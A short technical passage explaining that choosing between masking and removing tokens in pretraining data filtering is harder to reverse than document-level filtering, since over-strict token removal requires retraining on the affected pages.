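A developer using a token filter also has to choose in advance between masking and removing tokens, and this choice is harder to reverse than document filtering. If a document filter turns out to be too strict, the developer can train the model further on the pages it dropped. After token removal, the model has already trained on most of those pages with tokens missing, so correcting the mistake means training on them again.
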